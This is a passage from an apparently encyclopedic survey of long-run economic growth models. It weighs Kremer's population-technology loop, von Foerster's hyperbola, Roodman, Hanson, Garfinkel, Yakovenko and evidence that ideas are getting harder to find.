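| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | Hunting and gathering without either |

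The order by technology matches the order by land area. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so Kremer puts the probability of a match at 1 in 24 if population had no effect. He also considered Flinders Island, a much smaller island near Tasmania, whose last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Including it lowers the probability to 1 in 120. (Tasmanians had also lost some techniques that their ancestors had, which the simple model doesn't allow for.)

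But four or five cases are very few, and the probability of 1 in 24 assumes that every order would be equally likely if population had no effect. That isn't true if land area is correlated with anything else that helps technology. Larger regions tend to have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and a wider range of climates. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond argued that Eurasia had unusually many domesticable species, and that crops spread easily across it because so much of it lies at similar latitudes. That would put the Old World first even if the number of inventors made no difference. The regions also had different histories before the flood, since people had reached the Americas much later than most of the Old World.

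Kremer also tried to predict population densities in 1500. He assumed that every region started with 0.03 people per square kilometre and chose the research productivity that gave the correct density for the Old World. The model then predicts about 0.03 for both Australia and Tasmania. This is roughly right, but mainly because their populations barely grow from the assumed starting density. For the Americas it predicts 0.056, about a sixth of the figure in the table. Many historians think that more than 14 million people lived there. If so, the ranking would stay the same but this error would be larger.

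If research productivity had been just 1% higher, the model would have predicted an infinite Old World population before 1500. Kremer concedes that the model is sensitive to its starting conditions and that the data are poor. The ranking is modest evidence that population size matters, and the predicted densities add very little to it.

### How well the premises hold

Over thousands of years, population seems to have followed technology. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development* estimates that the Earth could support at most 10 million people by foraging. Population estimates that Taagepera collected range from 1 to 10 million for 10,000 BC, before farming spread, and reach about 100 million by 500 BC.

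In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared countries between the years 1 and 1500 and found that better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but had no clear effect on income per person. This fits the economist Thomas Malthus's argument that population grows until it uses up any gain in food.

The link is much looser over a century or two. In the figures Kremer used, China's population fell from 115 million to 86 million during the thirteenth century, when the Mongols conquered it, and Europe's fell from 79 million to 60 million in the century of the Black Death. Each region lost about a quarter of its people, but the survivors surely didn't lose a quarter of their techniques. World population also did not grow between the year 1, when it was 214 million, and 400, when it was 198 million, which Taagepera calls puzzling.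 More recently, fertility has fallen as people have become richer, so better technology no longer means faster population growth.

The causation could also run the other way. Ester Boserup argued that crowding forces people to adopt new techniques when their old ones can no longer feed them. Kremer replied that if necessity were the main cause, people should have put less effort into invention as their incomes rose. Instead, technological change sped up as incomes increased. His reply works better for the last few centuries than for earlier ones, when incomes hardly rose.

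Turchin and colleagues also object to the assumption that the whole world shared one pool of ideas for centuries or even millennia. It plainly didn't before 1492, but on Kremer's figures about 97% of people lived in the Old World in 1500, so a model of "the world" is effectively a model of Eurasia and Africa. Taagepera adds that ideas only had to reach the main population centres of Eurasia in much less time than the population took to double, which after the year 400 was about 1,000 years. That seems plausible for iron or the stirrup, but less so for places with little contact with the main trade routes.

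Turchin and colleagues tested this with military technology, using Seshat, a databank of historical societies. They recorded which of 46 military technologies each of 373 polities in 35 regions had, over almost 10,000 years. World population, closeness to the Silk Routes across Eurasia, and the arrival of iron and horse riding were all strong predictors of military technology, but a polity's own population had no major effect. This is what one would expect if armies copied their neighbours' weapons, and it supports both the idea of a shared pool and the premise that existing techniques lead to new ones. The evidence on world population is weaker than it looks, because world population has only one value at each date, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that was rising worldwide.

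It's harder to say whether population size matters more than institutions. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to collect the dates and places of innovations from Wikipedia articles, and finds that innovation is far more concentrated than population. For much of history, one continent or a few countries produced over half of the world's innovations, and innovations per person vary widely even among advanced economies. Wikipedia probably exaggerates the contrast because its editors know some countries' history better than others'. But differences this large would be hard to explain by population alone.

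Kremer accepts that institutions may matter more than population across countries or over short periods. He also allows that people may invent more when they are richer. Extra people could then reduce invention by making everyone poorer, but only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. He defends the model by arguing that differences in inventiveness average out over very long periods, while population keeps growing.

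Good and bad institutions would average out if they came and went at random, but institutions may have improved over time. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable* (Jones, 1999) simulates a model that includes both the population loop and changes in the share of output paid to inventors. In the simulation, a rise in that share was the most important factor in the transition to modern growth. This corresponds to a rise in *k* in the equation, which the population loop doesn't explain.

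## Whether the growth rate rose smoothly or in steps

If the loop between people and techniques explains long-run growth, the growth rate should have climbed gradually as the population grew. Many historians instead describe long eras of slow growth that ended in an agricultural and then an industrial revolution. Either way, growth is much faster now than it was 10,000 years ago. To choose between the two accounts, researchers have fitted curves to estimates of world population and world output, the usual stand-ins for technology over such long periods.

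### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known curve comes from three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, reasoned that most animals compete when they are crowded, which slows their growth, while people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the formula

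*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is practically the hyperbola of the earlier sections. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. *N* becomes infinite at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, with a margin of five and a half years either way. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

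The formula remained accurate longer than one might expect. The table compares it with population estimates from the United Nations and the World Bank.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

The formula's population figures were too low until the 1990s, even though the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Open Philanthropy. For early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, while the UN's 2024 projections give about 8.3 billion for 2026.

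The curve also fails when extended far enough back. It gives a plausible population of 200,000 a million years ago, but puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. So even a curve that matches two thousand years of estimates to within 7% may be useless outside that period, and we can't infer from its failure after 2000 whether growth was hyperbolic before then.

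### Growth that rises with size

Kremer tested the same idea on population estimates for the last million years. He calculated the growth rate between each estimate and the next, and related it to the population at the start of the interval. The general form of the relationship is

*g* = *sN*^*B*

where *g* is the growth rate, *s* is a constant, and *B* describes how strongly growth responds to size (0 for exponential growth, 1 for the hyperbola). Kremer's estimate of *B*, using data up to 1960, was 1.22, with a standard error of about 0.11. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a similar pattern for world output, with growth rates rising roughly in line with the size of the economy.

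For any *B* above 0, the curve reaches infinity after 1/(*Bg*) years, where *g* is the growth rate now.

| *B* | Growth rate when size doubles | Years to infinity, starting from 3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | Multiplies by 2.33 | 27 |
| 1 | Multiplies by 2 | 33 |
| 0.55 | Multiplies by 1.46 | 61 |
| 0.1 | Multiplies by 1.07 | 333 |
| 0 | Stays the same | Never |

David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy (a foundation that now calls itself Coefficient Giving), found a flaw in Kremer's statistics. Kremer's method treats the error in each interval as a separate accident. But a plague in one century leaves fewer people to have children and ideas in the next, so its effects carry forward. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a model in which random shocks arrive continuously and feed into later growth. Informally, the growth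 rate of world output *Y* is

*g* = *sY*^*B* + *δ* + random shocks

where *δ* allows for things wearing out or people forgetting them. Using output from 10,000 BC to 2019, his preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Other versions of the data gave values from 0.43 to 0.63.

Chance matters a great deal in this model. Roodman ran it forward twenty times from the output of 10,000 BC. In one run output reached infinity by 3000 BC, while in others it still hadn't by AD 5000. Starting from the output of 2019, however, the median date for reaching infinity is 2047, and the probability of never reaching it is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. He had hoped that adding randomness would make infinity merely possible, but it remained almost certain.

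Roodman also used the model to ask whether the industrial revolution was just a large random fluctuation. He fitted it to data up to 1700 only, and simulated the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He then repeated the exercise for later dates, adding the intervening data each time, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile too. If the model were right, any particular three dates in a row would all come out that high only one time in a thousand. (This overstates the case a little, because one notices the run only after looking at all the dates.)

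The last four values, all since 1990, were low. A smooth curve with an exponent of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but world output doubled from 2000 to 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. So the model captures the general rise over 12,000 years but underpredicts growth in the nineteenth century and overpredicts it in the last few decades, as one might expect if the growth rate had moved up a step and then stayed there.

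### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson proposed such steps in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which describes two million years of world output as three growth modes, each with a constant doubling time. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry. Farming and industry each grew more than a hundred times as fast as the mode before, and hunting and farming each multiplied output by a few hundred before the next mode took over.

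In the simplest version, total output is the sum of several economies that have always existed side by side. The fastest-growing one starts out too small to notice. Suppose a farming economy of size 1,000 doubles every 900 years, and an industrial economy of size 1 doubles every 15 years.

| Year | Farming | Industry | Growth rate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.08% |
| 50 | 1,039 | 10 | 0.12% |
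| 100 | 1,080 | 102 | 0.47% |
| 150 | 1,122 | 1,024 | 2.2% |
| 200 | 1,167 | 10,321 | 4.2% |
| 250 | 1,212 | 104,032 | 4.6% |

Neither economy's growth rate rises, but the growth rate of their total rises for two centuries and then levels off. Someone who saw only the first 200 years might well fit a hyperbola and predict that the total would become infinite. Hanson preferred a more complex way of combining the modes, in which farming replaced hunting but industry worked alongside farming. This made the industrial revolution the smoother of the two transitions.

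Hanson's doubling time for industry, 6.3 years, is hard to believe because it means growth of almost 12% a year, which the world economy has never come close to sustaining. In his model the industrial mode hasn't finished taking over, so growth should still be speeding up towards that rate. Recent slow growth is therefore a problem for him as well as for Roodman. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), which announced an early version of the work, gave a doubling time of 15 years. The estimate more than halved in two years, so it probably depends heavily on the details of the model.

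Roodman's more basic objection is that the sum of modes has little theory behind it. Taken literally, it means that the seeds of the industrial revolution, and of every revolution still to come, already existed two million years ago and only needed time to grow, and that nothing people do affects their timing. The population loop at least explains how the present state of the world leads to the next one.

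Hanson and AI Impacts both started from the economist Brad De Long's world output series. Hanson modified the prehistoric part, but much the same data have served as evidence for both steps and smooth acceleration.

### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel re-examined the data behind these curves in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and concluded that there is very little evidence of hyperbolic growth before the industrial era. The growth rate rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a trend of acceleration going back to the start of farming.

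His main complaint is that the early data are mostly guesses. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Roodman explains that different sources tend to agree on ancient populations because scholars copied and adjusted one another's figures. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas both he and Kremer used, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." One database Roodman used for his margins of error puts them at 100% for 10,000 BC, 75% for the year 1, 25% for 1700 and 1% for 2000.

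Estimating world output requires further guesses. Roodman assumed an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BC and filled the gaps between later estimates by supposing that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income dipping after the Black Death, although historians believe that Europeans who survived became richer. Before about 1500, a series of world output is largely a population series combined with an assumption about income, so the two can't count as independent evidence.

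Garfinkel's next objection would apply even to perfect data. He argued that Kremer's main regressions show only that growth has increased, which everyone knew. A series with no growth before 1700 and steady growth afterwards would also seem to show growth rising with population. Suppose a population stays at 500 million until 1700 and then grows by exactly 1% a year. Fitting a straight line to one observation per century from 1300 gives:

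| Century starting | Population at start (millions) | Actual growth | Growth on the fitted line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1300 | 500 | 0% | 0.27% | −0.27 |
| 1400 | 500 | 0% | 0.27% | −0.27 |
| 1500 | 500 | 0% | 0.27% | −0.27 |
| 1600 | 500 | 0% | 0.27% | −0.27 |
| 1700 | 500 | 1% | 0.27% | +0.73 |
| 1800 | 1,352 | 1% | 0.50% | +0.50 |
| 1900 | 3,658 | 1% | 1.13% | −0.13 |

Population has no effect on growth in this imaginary world, yet the line implies that every extra billion people adds 0.27 percentage points to the growth rate. Garfinkel therefore thinks Kremer's theory should be tested on the period before the industrial revolution, since rival theories also predict faster growth afterwards. When he fitted the relationship to the kind of data Kremer used, up to 1700, the confidence interval for *B* ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0, the value for plain exponential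 growth.

Garfinkel also looked at counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, which archaeologists use as a rough guide to how many people were alive in each period. Economists had rarely used these data. In several regions the counts show a burst of growth, which researchers usually link to the start of intensive farming. Garfinkel found this to be weak evidence against a steady hyperbolic trend, but he thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the counts can't distinguish the two views at all.

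Kremer's explanation also seemed too simple to him. Early farmers increased output by clearing land and spreading existing crops and animals, as well as by inventing things. In a deliberately unfair test of the theory, he imagined today's population living in 10,000 BC, on a larger planet, with only hunter-gatherer techniques. If inventions get even slightly harder to find as technology advances, Kremer's theory implies that these people would soon be innovating faster than we are, which is hard to believe when they would have no schools, printing or laboratories.

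### Replies from Roodman and Christiano

Roodman replied that much of Garfinkel's critique tests whether *B* is 1, as in Kremer's theory, even though output goes to infinity at a finite date for any *B* above 0. Garfinkel's interval excludes 1 but not 0.3, and with an exponent of 0.3 an economy growing at 3% would still reach infinity in 111 years. Garfinkel accepted this. An exponent between 0 and 1 would count against Kremer's version of the theory but not against acceleration in general.

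Roodman also defended the regressions. He pointed out that one can fit a line to almost anything, so the errors need checking too. If the line describes the real process, they should look random. In the table above they are negative four times, then positive twice, then negative again, which is a sign that the line is wrong. Kremer checked his errors for such patterns. This is a good answer to the claim that the regressions show nothing, though the check can't detect much with so few reliable early observations. Roodman's own errors also show a pattern, with a run of high values followed by a run of low ones.

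The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to rely on, and showed how much depends on them. If population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, then at the same rate it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the previous 10,000 years. About 200 million people were alive in the year 0, so there would have been only about 15,000 in 10,000 BC. Most estimates for that date are in the millions, so growth must have been slower at first and sped up later.

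But suppose the population only doubled between 0 and 1500. The same calculation then gives about 100-fold growth in the previous 10,000 years, and a starting population of 2 million. That is quite plausible, so growth needn't have accelerated before 1500. An error of 50% in the figure for the year 0 could be enough to change whether growth appears to have accelerated by then. Roodman tested his model against errors in the early data, and his median date barely moved, but he raised or lowered all the early values together, so his test doesn't cover the case where one of them is badly wrong and the rest are about right.

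Christiano nevertheless thought continuous acceleration more likely than steps. It needs fewer assumptions, whereas a model with three separate growth rates should fit better simply because it has more numbers to adjust. He also thought three exponentials fit the data after 1500, the most reliable part, very badly. Garfinkel answered that there is no reason to expect a messy worldwide transition to look like the sum of two neat curves, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas helped raise population in those centuries, a boost that may never recur.

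Garfinkel and Christiano also disagreed about what historians can add. Garfinkel listed many differences between farming and industrial societies, including energy sources, education, finance and organised research. Christiano objected that a long list makes a sudden jump less likely, because it requires an explanation of why everything on the list changed at once. Garfinkel replied that the changes may have triggered one another. In the economist Robert Allen's account, for example, trade raised English wages, and high wages combined with cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing.

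The two men disagree little about the early data, which both consider too poor to decide the matter. Garfinkel is surely right that the data don't demonstrate acceleration before 1500, but they don't demonstrate steady growth either. A preference for one or the other must therefore rest on something else, such as a taste for simple models or trust in historians' narratives.

### Yakovenko's four stages

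A more recent fit contains both smooth acceleration and a step. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, divides population since 10,000 BC into four stages. Until about 3000 BC it grew exponentially, doubling roughly every 1,900 years. It then accelerated mildly. One formula covers both stages:

*g* = (1/2,800)(1 + *N*/390 million)

When *N* is small, the growth rate is nearly constant at 1/2,800, or 0.036% a year. It has doubled by the time the population reaches 390 million. On this curve, the population would not reach infinity until 3130, and it would be about 0.8 billion today.

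The third stage begins around 1693, where the first curve crosses a much steeper one that fits the data from 1700 to 2000. At the crossing, the growth rate jumps from about 0.09% to 0.39% a year. Population then follows a hyperbola close to von Foerster's, which reaches infinity in 2030. So Yakovenko confirms the hyperbola for these three centuries but rejects it for the previous eleven thousand years. He attributes the change to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. The date seems too early for that, since coal didn't matter much to growth until the nineteenth century, as Garfinkel points out. The population estimates before 1700 are also guesswork, like everyone else's.

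In the fourth stage, from about 2000, population falls below the hyperbola. Yakovenko replaces the curve with

*N* = 2.63 × 10¹¹/√[(2030 − *t*)² + 32²]

Long before 2030 this formula is almost the same as the hyperbola. Near 2030 the 32 keeps the bottom of the fraction from reaching zero, so population peaks at 8.23 billion instead of becoming infinite, and then declines as fast as it rose. By 2062 it would be back to 5.8 billion.

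The UN's 2024 projections instead show the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, with close to 10 billion people alive in 2062. The UN projects births, deaths and migration by age and country, whereas Yakovenko extends a formula that he chose because it avoids infinity. His formula has to peak in the year the hyperbola would have reached infinity, and its decline has to mirror its rise, regardless of how many children people choose to have. The UN's figure for 2026, about 8.3 billion, is already above his maximum. (He used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, but they stood at 8.06 billion in 2023 and were growing by roughly 70 million a year.) The UN could be wrong about the 2080s, but a peak in 2030 followed by a rapid fall looks very unlikely.

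### What each description predicts

| Description | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues' hyperbola | Population becomes infinite in November 2026 |
| Roodman's random-growth model | World output explodes, most likely around 2047 |
| Hanson's growth modes | A new mode appears within about a century and doubles output in days |
| Garfinkel's single transition | No further acceleration follows from the trend |
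| Yakovenko's four stages | Population peaks in 2030 and then falls |

Roodman takes his result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might either grow enormously or collapse, not as a forecast of infinite output. In one simulation, he let growth use up natural resources, and output rose sharply and then crashed. He favors AI as the possible cause of a new growth explosion, since it might do for thinking what engines did for muscle.

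Hanson's forecast rests on even less evidence. To date the next mode, he has to assume that industry, too, will multiply output by a few hundred before something replaces it. World output in 2019 was about 100 times that of 1820, so on that assumption roughly two more doublings remain, which would take about 40 years at the pace since 2000. He bases his estimate of how fast the next mode will grow on only two earlier jumps, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry.

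Even if the growth rate rose in steps, it could rise again. Garfinkel remarked that if it has jumped twice, a simple extrapolation might make a third jump more likely than not, depending on one's starting assumptions. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that we should give explosive growth some probability because growth has sped up before, even if we trust no particular model of why. Christiano's conclusion from history is "maybe, maybe not", which would still change the view of anyone who had assumed that the next century must resemble the last.

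Two jumps are too few to tell whether the underlying process is smooth or stepped. Christiano simulated histories in which growth accelerated continuously but with random shocks, and two separate curves spliced together often looked like a good fit. The reverse mistake is just as easy to make, because a jump between two constant rates can look like two centuries of smooth acceleration, as in the example of farming and industry.

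More independent histories would help, and regions isolated by the sea could in principle provide them. But for the Americas before Columbus, McEvedy and Jones give population estimates for only seven dates in more than 11,000 years.

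## Why growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century

Growth stopped accelerating in the richest countries long ago, whether it had earlier sped up smoothly or in steps. Output per person in the United States grew by about 2% a year on average between 1870 and 2007, a period that includes two world wars and the Great Depression. From 2007 to 2024 it grew by only about 1.2% a year.

Income per person can't have grown by 2% a year for long before 1870. At that rate, an American income of $4,000 in 1870 would imply that people were living on about $1.45 a year in 1470. So growth in income per person accelerated and then levelled off. World output went on accelerating until about the 1960s, partly because more countries industrialised, which raised the world's average growth rate even though the leaders were growing no faster.

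This levelling off is surprising because people now put far more work into research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research effort in the United States has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. If technology improved at a rate proportional to the number of inventors, as in the simplest model of the population loop, it would now be improving 23 times as fast as it did then. Instead, total factor productivity growth has fallen by almost half.

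### Richer people had fewer children

One explanation is that better technology stopped leading to more people. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, the American blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argued that the population loop began to break down when technology started to improve faster than people could reproduce, so they grew richer instead of more numerous. Later, they chose to have fewer children than they could afford. Because "tractors can't invent things", as he put it, machines replaced the missing workers but not the missing inventors.

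The demographic transition is the change from high to low death and birth rates. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have just over two today. The world population growth rate has more than halved since 1968, to less than 0.9% a year.

Some of Alexander's dates don't hold up. Following a suggestion by Paul Christiano, he thought technology began to outrun reproduction in England around 1650. But the English economy was growing by about 1% a year at most, while the settler population of North America was doubling about every 25 years, or growing by almost 3% a year. England's population stayed flat in the late seventeenth century because of disease and late marriage, not a biological limit on births.

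Population growth didn't fall below the rate implied by von Foerster's hyperbola until the mid-1970s, so 1960 is also too early a date for the slowdown. In 1968, the hyperbola implies growth of 1.7%, but actual growth was 2.1%.

A more serious problem is that income growth in the United States, the leading economy, had levelled off long before either date. Between 1870 and 1960, world population growth rose from well under 1% a year to nearly 2%. If more people meant faster invention, American income growth should have kept accelerating over that period, but it didn't. Alexander's partial answer is that most inventions came from a few advanced countries, where population growth slowed earlier. But growth in the number of researchers in those countries didn't slow. The US population only slightly more than doubled between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research effort rose 23-fold because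 a growing share of workers went into research.

Falling birth rates therefore explain why world population stopped accelerating and largely explain why total output did, but they don't explain why so much extra research failed to make technology improve faster.

### More research for the same growth

Bloom and colleagues argue that growth stopped accelerating because ideas have become harder to find. They measure research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college. This keeps rising salaries from being counted as rising research effort. It also gives less weight to less talented researchers, who presumably earn less.

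"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth in the whole American economy by total factor productivity, and research by investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes films and music. On these figures, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5% a year. Research increased by a factor of 23, so research productivity would have fallen by that much even if growth had not slowed. Slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than 2.

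Figures for the whole economy could be misleading, though. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product still has as many researchers as before and may improve as fast as before. To check this, Bloom and colleagues looked at particular fields.

| Field | Period | What they measured | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of |
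|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | 18 | 18 |
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 23 | 52 |
| Wheat seed | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 6 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 24 | 25 |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 14 | 5 |

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures medical progress in years of life saved rather than percentage growth, because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years per decade. New drug approvals per unit of research fell to one eleventh of their 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to one fifth by 2014. Among publicly traded American companies, research productivity fell by about 9% a year, though sales and share prices are crude measures of a company's ideas.

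The size of the decline in research productivity depends heavily on what counts as research. For chips, productivity fell by a factor of 8 to 26, depending on how much of each company's spending is counted. For corn, the factor drops from 52 to 12 if research on pesticides and herbicides is included, and for cotton that broader measure shows productivity rising. The medical figures seem the weakest because they measure effort by counting publications about clinical trials, and that count can rise because employers reward publishing. Counting all cancer publications instead of only those on trials shrinks the decline from a factor of 5 to 1.2. Still, research productivity fell in nearly every case, and counting errors seem unlikely to explain all of that.

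### Harder to find, or harder to grow by a percentage?

A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned measuring research productivity by percentage growth, because a researcher who adds the same amount to the stock of knowledge every year then appears less and less productive. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

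Measuring research output in absolute rather than percentage terms makes a huge difference for chips. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew about three-million-fold. With 18 times as many researchers, each one was adding about 160,000 times as many transistors a year by the end. The choice of measure matters much less for the whole economy. Total factor productivity roughly tripled over the period, so each researcher's contribution fell by a factor of about 14 in absolute terms and 41 in percentage terms. Percentages are the right measure for deciding whether the growth rate keeps rising.

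Two newer studies suggest that researchers are still finding ideas easily enough. One of them, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), tracked the patents of all American firms over 45 years. It found that patents per unit of research had increased, and that firms whose patents grew faster had faster productivity growth, much as before. The part of firms' growth that their patents didn't explain had declined. This points to causes outside research, such as weaker competition. But the result depends on patents being a fair measure of ideas, and firms might have learned to get more patents out of each idea.

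*The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 US Census Bureau working paper, covers manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. It reports that the returns firms earned on research rose sharply, while research became obsolete faster and technological rivalry between firms increased.

Research can earn high returns for firms but low returns for the economy. Suppose each of two firms does research that raises its own sales by $3 million, of which $2 million comes from customers taken from the other. Each firm's research is worth $3 million to it, but together they gain only $2 million, because most of each firm's gain is the other's loss. If rivalry grows, firms can get more from their research while the economy gets less.

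Neither study overturns the fact that the economy now gets less growth per researcher. The dispute is about why, which matters for policy. The Economic Innovation Group, an American policy organisation, points out in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that adding researchers, human or artificial, should help if scarce ideas are the problem, but may do little if the problem lies elsewhere.

### Jones's model

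Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had proposed a model in 1995 that accounts for steady growth despite falling research productivity. In its simplest form,

*g* = *kSA*^(−*β*)

where *g* is the growth rate of technology, *S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of technology and *k* is a constant. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *β* is 3, a 1% increase in the stock lowers research productivity by about 3%. (This is the general equation for the population loop with *a* = 1 and *β* = 1 − *b*.)

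For growth to stay constant, the number of researchers has to rise just fast enough to make up for falling research productivity. If the stock grows at rate *g*, research productivity falls at rate *βg*, so the number of researchers must grow at *βg* too. Turning this around gives a simpler form of Kremer's formula for long-run growth,

*g* = *n*/*β*

where *n* is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers is growing, and not on how many there are. Doubling the number once and then holding it there would speed up growth for a while, but not permanently.

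Bloom and colleagues estimate *β* at 3.4 for the American economy, 7.2 for corn seed and only 0.2 for chips. So the difficulty of finding ideas for better chips has grown rather slowly relative to how much chips have improved. Productivity in chip research fell so fast because companies added so many researchers, presumably since better chips are useful almost everywhere.

These estimates fit badly with the population loop. Kremer's estimate of *b* = 0.4 corresponds to a *β* of 0.6, whereas a *β* of 3.4 means *b* is −2.4. On Kremer's assumptions about farming, growth accelerates only if 3*a* + *b* is more than 1. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −2.4 the total is 0.6, so growth would have slowed throughout history. Perhaps ideas became harder to find much faster in the twentieth century than before. Or perhaps the number of researchers grew less than the figures show, because many people in the 1930s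 invented things in workshops without anyone recording it as research. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that failing to count some research in the early years would exaggerate the decline.

Suppose that *β* is 3 and the number of researchers has been growing by 4.5% a year, so technology grows by 1.5% a year. If the number of researchers then stops growing, technology's growth rate after *t* years is 1.5%/(1 + 0.045*t*).

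| Years after the number stops rising | Growth rate | Stock of technology | Stock if the number had kept rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 113 | 116 |
| 20 | 0.8% | 124 | 135 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 148 | 212 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 177 | 448 |

In this example, nobody loses a technique or stops working. The stock keeps rising without reaching a ceiling, but its growth rate halves in about 22 years and continues to fall towards zero.

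The number of researchers can't grow faster than the population forever, because eventually everyone would be a researcher. Once their share of the population levels off, *n* equals the population growth rate. At today's rate of less than 0.9% a year and a *β* of 3, technology would grow by less than 0.3% a year. If population stops growing later this century, as the UN projects, technological growth would fade as it does in the table, unless machines took over the research. The demographic transition may therefore affect growth more in the next hundred years than it did in the last hundred.

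Bloom and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in place. They suggest that slower growth in research may already have contributed to the worldwide productivity slowdown of the early twenty-first century.

### Inventions that could happen only once

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 was unique because many of its great inventions "could happen only once". The switch from carrying water to having it run from a tap, for example, can't be repeated. Other inventions reached natural limits. Once air conditioning has made a hot room comfortable, there is little left to gain from cooling it further.

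In *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017), Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, responds to Gordon. He doesn't deny that people make the easiest inventions first, but he thinks science lets them make harder ones. Technology in turn helps science by giving scientists better instruments to detect things that human senses can't.

The steam engine illustrates this. Seventeenth-century experiments established that air has pressure and that a vacuum is possible. Denis Papin used these findings in a working model of an engine in the 1690s, and Thomas Newcomen had a full-sized one running by 1712. A later steam engine inspired Sadi Carnot's 1824 essay, which pioneered thermodynamics. Mokyr's many other examples include X-ray crystallography, which revealed the structure of DNA and contributed to 29 other projects that won Nobel prizes. Mokyr expects computers and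 lasers to do as much for science in this century as the telescope and the microscope did in the seventeenth.

This is a good answer to Gordon's argument about uniqueness. Every invention can happen only once, so Gordon has to show that later inventions will matter less, but nobody in 1870 could have listed antibiotics or air travel among those still to come. It's a weaker answer to Bloom and colleagues. The researchers they studied already had better instruments, such as computers and lasers, which may have slowed the decline in research productivity but didn't prevent it.

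Gordon and Mokyr also disagree about whether growth has really slowed. In Gordon's figures, total factor productivity grew by 1.03% a year from 1994 to 2004 and by 0.4% a year from 2004 to 2014. Mokyr replies that the official figures miss many improvements in quality and variety. The average American supermarket stocked about 9,000 products in 1975 and 47,000 in 2008. The official figures may also be missing more improvements over time, because services such as health care, where improvements are especially hard to measure, make up a growing part of the economy.

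He adds that economists overstated earlier growth because they ignored the damage it did. If a wind farm producing electricity at 15.5 cents a unit replaces a coal plant producing it at 15 cents, measured productivity falls by about 3%, even though the wind farm avoids climate damage that the coal plant was never charged for. If the accounts had included that damage all along, measured productivity would have grown more slowly in the age of coal, and the recent slowdown would look smaller.

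Errors of this kind could well hide the 0.6-percentage-point difference between Gordon's two decades, but not a 41-fold fall in research productivity. If measured growth is 1% a year, actual growth would have to be an implausible 41% a year for research productivity to have stayed constant.

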